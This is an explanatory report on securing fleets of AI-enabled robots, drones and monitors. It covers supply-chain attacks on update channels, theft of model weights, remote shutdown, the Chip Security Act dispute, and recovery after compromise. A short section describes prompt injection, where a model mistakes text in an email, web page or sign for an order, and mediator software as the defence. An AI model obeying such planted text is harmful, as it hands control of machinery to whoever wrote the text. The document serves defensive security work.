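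The Bybit thieves did not need to steal a key. According to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM, employees could have checked the transfer on the separate devices that held their keys, but they approved it without verifying the full details there. People who sign software updates can make the same mistake. If three engineers in different countries sign after reading the same build server's report, an intruder on that server can deceive all three with one false report, so requiring three keys adds very little security.

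Common suppliers are hard to avoid. Tens of thousands of packages depend on Axios, so two companies with different build systems and different staff may both have it in their software. In November 2026 an attacker took over the update system of the program cPGuard and reached nearly 3,000 of its customers' servers (Zorz (2026), *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers*). Risky Bulletin's *Supply chain attack plants backdoor on Android tablets* reported tampered firmware on tablets from several makers, in updates going back to August 2023. Before a company counts its channels as separate, it should list the libraries, cloud accounts and outside staff that the channels share.

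### Weights that travel through every channel

Splitting updates across several channels limits how many devices an attacker can reach by taking over one of them, but it doesn't limit theft in the same way because every channel carries the same weights. If each channel has an independent 1% yearly chance of being compromised, and any compromise exposes the weights, moving from one channel to ten raises the yearly chance of theft from 1% to 9.6% without reducing the loss from a theft.

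Requiring two signatures does little to prevent weight theft either. Devices check signatures before they install an update, but an intruder who can read the files on a build server can copy the weights without signing or installing anything.

A company can keep the weights out of most update channels. For example, software fixes, which are usually more frequent, could go through ten channels while new weights go through one. The company might also encrypt the weights on a well-guarded system before they enter any channel and send the decryption keys to the devices separately, so the build and download servers would handle only a file they can't decrypt.

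If the program that runs the model on a device can read the weights, a tampered update to that program may be able to send them out. Protected hardware and limits on how much data a device can transmit make this harder. But a company that wants to keep its weights secret also has to guard the channels that carry ordinary software.

### What each defence misses

Requiring several signers protects against a stolen key or one dishonest employee. It fails if they all approve a file that someone has already altered. Each signer should therefore check the update independently, preferably on equipment from a different supplier.

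In a staged release, the company first sends an update to a small share of its devices and waits for problems. If CrowdStrike had begun with 1% of the computers that crashed, it might have seen the fault after 85,000 crashes instead of 8.5 million. Staging is much less effective against an attack designed to go unnoticed. In the ASUS attack, a first stage of 1,000 randomly chosen computers would have had about a 70% chance of including at least one target, but would have included only 1.2 targets on average. Someone would still have had to notice the tampering, and users of the other computers had no reason to complain.

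Signatures on old updates usually remain valid, so an intruder who controls a download server could use a genuine old update to bring back a flaw the company has already fixed. Devices can prevent this by refusing any version older than the one they have. This check doesn't help if the newest version is malicious, and it can delay recovery from an honest mistake, because a company that wants to return to last month's model has to sign it again under a new version number.

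A public log is a permanent list of the fingerprints of all released updates that outsiders can read. If devices refuse updates that are not in the log, an attacker can't secretly send a special version to one customer. Apple uses such a log for the servers that handle its phones' harder AI requests. A log would have helped against the hackers at AOMEI, who restored the genuine files within minutes and left investigators little to find. But SolarWinds' tampered updates would have appeared in a log as ordinary releases, because the company believed they were. Somebody also has to read the log and know which releases to expect.

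Reproducible builds address the SolarWinds problem. The company sets up its software so that the same source code always produces an identical file. An independent group can then build the update on its own computers and compare fingerprints, which won't match if an intruder on the company's build server has altered the update. This doesn't reveal malicious source code, since both builds would contain the same backdoor. A key part of the malicious code in XZ Utils was in the release package but not in the project's public repository, so comparing the two would have shown a difference.

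Reproducible builds don't work well for weights. Training spreads the calculation over many processors, and differences in the order of additions change the rounding, so two runs with the same data usually produce slightly different weights. For a leading model, repeating the training would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars. An outsider may therefore be able to confirm that a robot's software came from its published source code, but not that its model came from the stated training data.

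A tampered model is also harder to recognise than tampered software. Engineers can read source code, but nobody can reliably tell from a model's billions of numbers whether it will ignore a certain kind of road sign. If someone sabotages the model before the company signs it, the signature will still be genuine. Requiring several signers, keeping a public log and blocking old versions would not stop the sabotaged model, though testing may still catch it.

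Even a sound model can fail if someone alters the software around it. Oesch and colleagues recommend an approved list for each device that covers the model, the program that prepares its inputs, the software that runs it and the chip's settings. Checking only the weights would miss a change to the program that prepares a robot's camera images.

Waiting before installing an update gives other people time to find a problem. OpenAI now has some of its systems refuse packages that are too new. A one-day wait would have avoided the malicious version of Axios. In June 2026, Microsoft introduced a two-hour wait for automatic extension updates in its code editor, VS Code, according to SC Media's *Supply chain*. Two hours might have been too short for Axios, and no practical wait would have been long enough for SolarWinds, whose customers had the backdoor for months.

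Waiting to install updates also leaves known flaws unpatched, and AI models can now turn a published fix into a working attack for about $1,000. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of receiving a tampered update, and waiting a week would let it avoid half of these. Waiting then lowers its yearly risk by half a percentage point. But if it delays ten important fixes a year, and each week of delay carries a 0.1% chance of a break-in, waiting adds about one percentage point of risk, so the company is worse off.

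It would be better to delay ordinary updates and install urgent fixes quickly. An attacker will try to make a tampered update look urgent, so urgent fixes should require at least as many signatures as ordinary ones.

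## Remote commands and remote shutdown

A command link, unlike an update channel, directs a device without changing its software. A delivery robot can already drive, park and unlock its lid, so someone who controls its command link can empty it or leave it in the middle of a road. That person can use only the functions the robot already has, and can't order it to send out its weights if its makers gave it no way to do that.

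Orders are harder to guard than updates. A company may release an update once a month and can spend days testing it and collecting signatures. A dispatcher sends hundreds of orders a day and expects the robots to obey within seconds, so three people can't approve each one. Signing the orders still helps, especially if each has a serial number so that an old order can't be reused. But if an intruder has the dispatcher's password, the company's system will sign the intruder's orders.

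However, a bad command is usually easier to recover from than a bad update. The command normally stops mattering once the owner regains the link and sends a better one, while the update stays on the device until someone removes it.

### Three fleets that outsiders reached from one place

Verkada's customers watch their security cameras through the company's cloud service. In March 2021 hackers broke into a server that Verkada's support team used to maintain cameras in bulk, which let them view about 150,000 cameras in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. Oesch and colleagues attribute the break-in to a lack of basic protections, including strong passwords and proper network controls, and note that the hackers also reached audio recordings, addresses and Wi-Fi credentials. Verkada learned of the intrusion only after the hackers told the press. It shut them out by disabling its internal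 administrator accounts, and later said they had viewed images from fewer than a hundred customers.

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers used a badly configured remote-access system to enter the network used to manage modems for customers of the satellite company Viasat. They sent the modems genuine management commands that overwrote part of their memory. Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost their connections. The modems were not physically damaged, but many could no longer get online to receive a repair, and Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. Western governments blamed Russia.

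The third case dates from February 2026, when Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum cleaner with a game controller. He found that DJI's servers also gave him access to about 7,000 vacuums belonging to other people in 24 countries, including their cameras, microphones and floor plans. The servers checked that his login was genuine but not which vacuums he owned. DJI fixed the flaw with two automatic updates.

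| Case | What failed | Devices exposed | How the company restored control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verkada, 2021 | Poorly protected support system with access to every customer | About 150,000 cameras | Disabled internal administrator accounts |
| Viasat, 2022 | Badly configured remote access to the management network | Tens of thousands of modems | Shipped nearly 30,000 replacements |
| DJI Romo, 2026 | Servers did not check which devices a user owned | About 7,000 vacuums | Two automatic updates |

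None of these attacks required a signing key. Each company had a central system that could reach every device, and an outsider gained access to it. Recovery depended much less on the number of devices than on what the commands could do. Verkada regained control of 150,000 devices by changing accounts at its own offices, while Viasat had to replace hardware because an ordinary command could overwrite a modem's memory. A command that can overwrite a device's memory is effectively an update, and a company should require the same signatures for it as for any other update.

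### Orders that arrive as text

A model that takes instructions in everyday language may have an unplanned command link, because it can mistake text in an email, on a web page or on a sign for an order. This problem is called prompt injection, and Microsoft advises owners to assume that it will happen. Digital signatures don't prevent it, because they can prove where a document came from but not that it is safe for a model to read.

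Microsoft recommends putting a mediator, which is ordinary software with fixed rules, between the model and the machinery. The model proposes an action, and the mediator's rules determine whether it is allowed, within what limits and how often. A delivery robot's mediator might let the model choose any route but keep the lid locked except at the customer's address.

The same rules can limit what people can do. If each dispatcher's account can direct only 50 of the two thousand robots, a stolen password exposes 2.5% of the fleet. A mediator can't ensure that every permitted action is safe, since a robot on a permitted route can still hit someone. For actions with serious or irreversible consequences, Microsoft therefore wants independent approval, a physical interlock or a design that fails safely.

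### Who holds the switch

The most contested remote command is shutdown. An owner who can shut down a device remotely can limit the harm if it is stolen or misbehaves. In 2022 Russian soldiers took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a dealer in the Ukrainian city of Melitopol and moved some of them to Chechnya. According to CNN, they then found the machines had been locked remotely. The soldiers couldn't use the machines to harvest, although they could still sell them for parts.

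A remote shutdown command can also disable devices that nobody has stolen. In 2010, a car dealer in Austin, Texas, used remote immobilisers on the cars of customers who might fall behind with their payments. A former employee got into the system with a colleague's login and stopped cars from starting or set off their horns, affecting more than 100 customers. The dealer regained control by changing its staff's passwords.

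In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, Nvidia compared a shutdown feature in its AI chips to a car whose dealership keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It called such features a gift to hackers and a single point of failure, and noted that its chips are also in medical scanners and air-traffic radar. It also cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read messages. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and the government's access made users distrust it.

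Nvidia distinguished these remote controls from features such as "find my phone", because the phone's owner chooses and controls those features. That distinction explains much of the disagreement. A hospital that can turn off its own scanner remotely takes on hardly any new risk if it guards the control properly. If the chipmaker or a government controls the switch, the hospital also depends on their security and judgement.

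### The dispute over AI chips

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Smugglers still brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into the country in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate cited in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). Smuggled chips would be easier to find if they could report their location, and they would be of little use to buyers if they didn't work in restricted countries.

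Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* described a plan by US Representative Bill Foster to track chips and, as a stronger measure, prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. Nvidia therefore had a real proposal to oppose and a commercial reason to oppose it. Its statement came shortly after a Chinese regulator had summoned it over alleged backdoors, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

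The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, focuses on chip location. It allows location to be checked by sending the chip a signal and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 0.8 milliseconds after the signal is sent has come from at most 80 kilometres (50 miles) away. A delay can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. Sites without a network connection could use inspections or written certification instead.

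In *The Chip Security Act*, CAIS Action Fund answers Nvidia on behalf of the bill's supporters. The group argues that the timing software would need no new hardware, could not see what a chip was calculating and could not turn it off, so a chip would keep working even if smugglers had moved it. The group adds that companies, not the government, would hold the location data and would report only credible evidence of smuggling or tampering.

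The group also claims that the bill forbids kill switches, but the passage it quotes says only that the law may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area). A company could still add one voluntarily. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* read a draft as prohibiting features that disable a chip without due process, which might leave room for a shutdown after a legal procedure. According to FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, the March 2026 version still barred the required mechanisms from affecting how chips function.

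Opponents also object to the location checks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the added features could compromise the systems that depend on the chips. This is a fair concern, since any new software can have flaws. But a flaw in a program that only answers timing signals should be easier to contain than a flaw in one that can stop the chip. The greater risk may be the channel that delivers the program, because whoever can install location software on thousands of chips could install other software the same way. That risk is not entirely new, since Nvidia already sends its customers drivers and firmware.

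Nvidia's position has moved closer to the supporters'. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, according to Foster, Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions that they could carry out the checks, even though Nvidia's industry association had called them "potentially infeasible". *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to help prevent smuggling. These customers will know about the software, as Nvidia's 2025 statement had demanded, but they can no longer opt out of it.

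For location checks without a shutdown feature, the supporters have the better argument. The Clipper Chip and parking brake arguments are good objections to a switch, but the bill doesn't require one. Nvidia's example of medical scanners is also weak against this bill, because CSIS found that the draft excluded consumer hardware and edge devices. But the law can do less without a switch. When a check fails, somebody has to find the chip and take it back or punish the seller, and the chip can keep running in the meantime. A June 2026 amendment from the House Rules Committee (2026) would let the Commerce Department require a report whenever a mechanism fails to provide confirmation.

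Inspections could fill some of the gap. CSET's *Export Controls* favoured timing checks backed by a small number of physical inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objected that the March version of the Act called for "periodic" inspections without requiring surprise visits, so companies could move anything incriminating off-site before the inspectors arrived.

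The Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval its backers needed, agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Five days later a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which includes new chip-tracking requirements, and the House could vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that Congress was on course to pass it within days. The checks would come later, because the March version of the Act gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require them.

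### A hospital monitor and a military drone

Whether a remote stop is worth having depends on the device. Let r be the share of devices that are stolen or start to misbehave in a year, and u the share of those that a stop order would reach. Let s be the yearly chance that an intruder seizes the switch and stops the whole fleet. If stopping a bad device prevents harm b, and stopping a good one causes harm c, the switch does more good than harm on average when, roughly,

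r × u × b > s × c

The size of the fleet drops out, because a larger fleet has proportionally more bad devices to stop and more good ones to lose.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that for heart monitors in a hospital r is 0.1%, a stop order reaches 90% of the bad monitors, and s is 1%. The switch is then worth having only if a bad monitor does at least 11 times as much harm as a good one that has stopped. That condition is hard to meet, because a nurse can already turn off a faulty monitor at the bedside and a stopped monitor may miss a cardiac arrest. If the switch needed two of three independent keys, as an update can, s might fall to 0.03% and the required harm ratio to about a third. The hospital might then want the switch for faults that a nurse can't see, but an order that sounds an alarm and calls somebody to the bed would usually be safer than one that turns the monitor off.

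An army loses many more drones. If the enemy captures 20% a year and a stop order reaches only a tenth of those, because the rest are jammed, broken or switched off, the ratio is a half. Stopping a captured drone then needs to prevent only half as much harm as losing a good one causes. That seems plausible if the captured drone is armed or still trusted by the other drones.

However, the formula makes the drone's switch look better than it is. A hostile state would try much harder to seize a switch that could ground an army's drones, so 1% may be far too low. It would also choose when to use the switch, and losing a thousand drones during an attack is much worse than losing them one by one over several years, although the average is the same. A drone shut down in the air also has to fly home, crash, or land where the enemy may pick it up.

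Limiting how many drones one officer can shut down per hour reduces the danger that an intruder will use remote shutdown to ground the fleet. If the limit is 20 an hour and the army has 2,000 drones, an intruder with that officer's access needs more than four days to ground them all, and somebody will probably notice on the first day. The army can still shut down individual captured drones. But the limit is too slow if a bad update makes every drone dangerous at once, so the army would also need a faster shutdown that requires several people's approval.

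### What revocation can do

If thieves steal a delivery robot and the company revokes its credentials, the company's servers can reject them immediately, whether or not the robot is online. The robot then gets no new maps, updates or decryption keys, and it can't use the company's network to reach other robots.

A stolen robot may never receive the revocation. If it is in a metal shed without a signal, it will keep running on the keys and software it already has. Other robots that accept its messages also need to receive the revocation, and any that are out of contact will keep accepting those messages until they reconnect. An expiring permission would eventually stop a stolen robot that stayed offline, but it would also stop a legitimate robot that had been out of range for too long.

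Oesch and colleagues stress that revocation cannot recall weights that someone has already extracted. As with the leaked AACS keys, revocation protects only what the owner releases afterwards. It also does not protect the rest of the fleet from weaknesses that the thieves have found in the robot's model or firmware.

Revocation works well only if each device has its own credentials and few permissions, as Oesch and colleagues recommend. If all two thousand robots share one password, the company must either leave the stolen robot connected or cut off the other 1,999 until it has given them a new one. If devices can't start without a current key, anyone who can revoke the keys can also stop the fleet, so the company has to guard that power as carefully as the stop command.

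### When a device loses contact

A device that loses its command link can continue as before, continue with reduced powers, or stop. Oesch and colleagues want owners to decide in advance what the device may keep doing while nobody can verify its state.

| Response | Heart monitor | Delivery robot | Armed drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Still watches the patient | May drive into a street the dispatcher has just closed | May attack a target after its operator has called off the attack |
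| Reduced powers | Sounds alarms, but accepts no remote changes | Drives slowly to a safe place and keeps its lid locked | Flies home without using its weapons |
| Stop | Leaves the patient unwatched | May block a pavement or crossing | Crashes, or lands where the enemy can take it |

Continuing to run without a connection worked well during the attack on Viasat. The German manufacturer Enercon lost its remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines, but they went on producing electricity automatically. Enercon could no longer monitor or reset them remotely, so technicians had to deal with faults on site. If the turbines had been designed to stop when they lost their connection, the attack on modems would also have disrupted the power supply.

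A system that waits for remote instructions can also cause trouble. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request to the company's staff for confirmation first. So many requests arrived at once that the replies were slow, and some cars stood still and blocked traffic. The link still worked at least partly, but the company had too few people to handle a problem that affected the whole fleet at once.

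How a drone is set to respond when it loses contact also affects what a jammer can achieve. If the drone stops, anyone who can jam it can stop it without a password. If it continues its attack, a jammer can block the order to call the attack off. Letting the drone keep operating with reduced powers is often the best compromise, because jamming can't easily disable it and it isn't free to do the most dangerous things. However, an army's drones may mostly fly home if they are constantly jammed.

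A device's powers can also shrink the longer it is out of contact. A delivery robot might work normally for the first ten minutes, because short gaps in coverage are common, then finish only its current delivery, and after an hour park and wait for a technician. A heart monitor should probably keep monitoring its patient for as long as it has power. Both devices would have to wait until contact returns before doing anything irreversible that needs outside approval.

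### Quarantine and recovery

An owner who suspects that a device is compromised can quarantine it, cutting it off from the rest of the fleet during an investigation. The owner runs a considerable risk of quarantining a healthy device by mistake, because compromised devices are usually rare.

Suppose ten heart monitors in a fleet of 10,000 are compromised. A test detects 90% of the compromised monitors and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones. It will flag nine compromised monitors and about a hundred healthy ones, so only about 8% of the alarms are genuine. Shutting down every flagged monitor would stop about eleven healthy ones for each compromised one.

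If the owner tested the flagged devices again, with the same accuracy but independent errors, about eight compromised devices and one healthy one would still be flagged. The owner would miss about two compromised devices and would have to wait for the results. Tests that rely on the same evidence tend to produce the same errors, so the second test should be of a different kind, such as a technician's inspection after an automatic check.

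In the meantime, the owner can take precautions that do little harm if the warning is false. A hospital could disconnect a suspect monitor from its network, leave the bedside alarm on and bring a replacement before turning it off. An army could order a suspect drone home and tell the other drones to ignore its messages. Both precautions work only if the device still does its basic job. If a monitor may be showing false readings, staff have to watch the patient themselves until the replacement arrives.

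To return a device to service, the owner has to remove the intruder's changes and repair the flaw that let the intruder in, then give the device new credentials. The owner can then ask for an attestation from the device's hardware, but Oesch and colleagues point out that this shows the device's state only at the moment of the check. A device that passes but still has the flaw may be compromised again the next day.

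The repair also needs a working route to the device. If an intruder controls the command link, the owner can't rely on it to send a stop order or recovery instructions. A separate recovery channel helps, but it gives intruders another channel to attack. It should therefore do very little, for example only restart the device into a protected mode that accepts only signed repairs.

Oesch and colleagues treat much of this as unsolved. They ask how an owner can trust a device again after a compromise, and which functions should stay available during the repair. They want researchers to test recovery plans in realistic failures and attacks, as well as measuring detector accuracy. For a fleet of robots, a useful exercise would be to cut a few dozen off from the network, wrongly flag some healthy ones, and count how many are safely back at work by evening.
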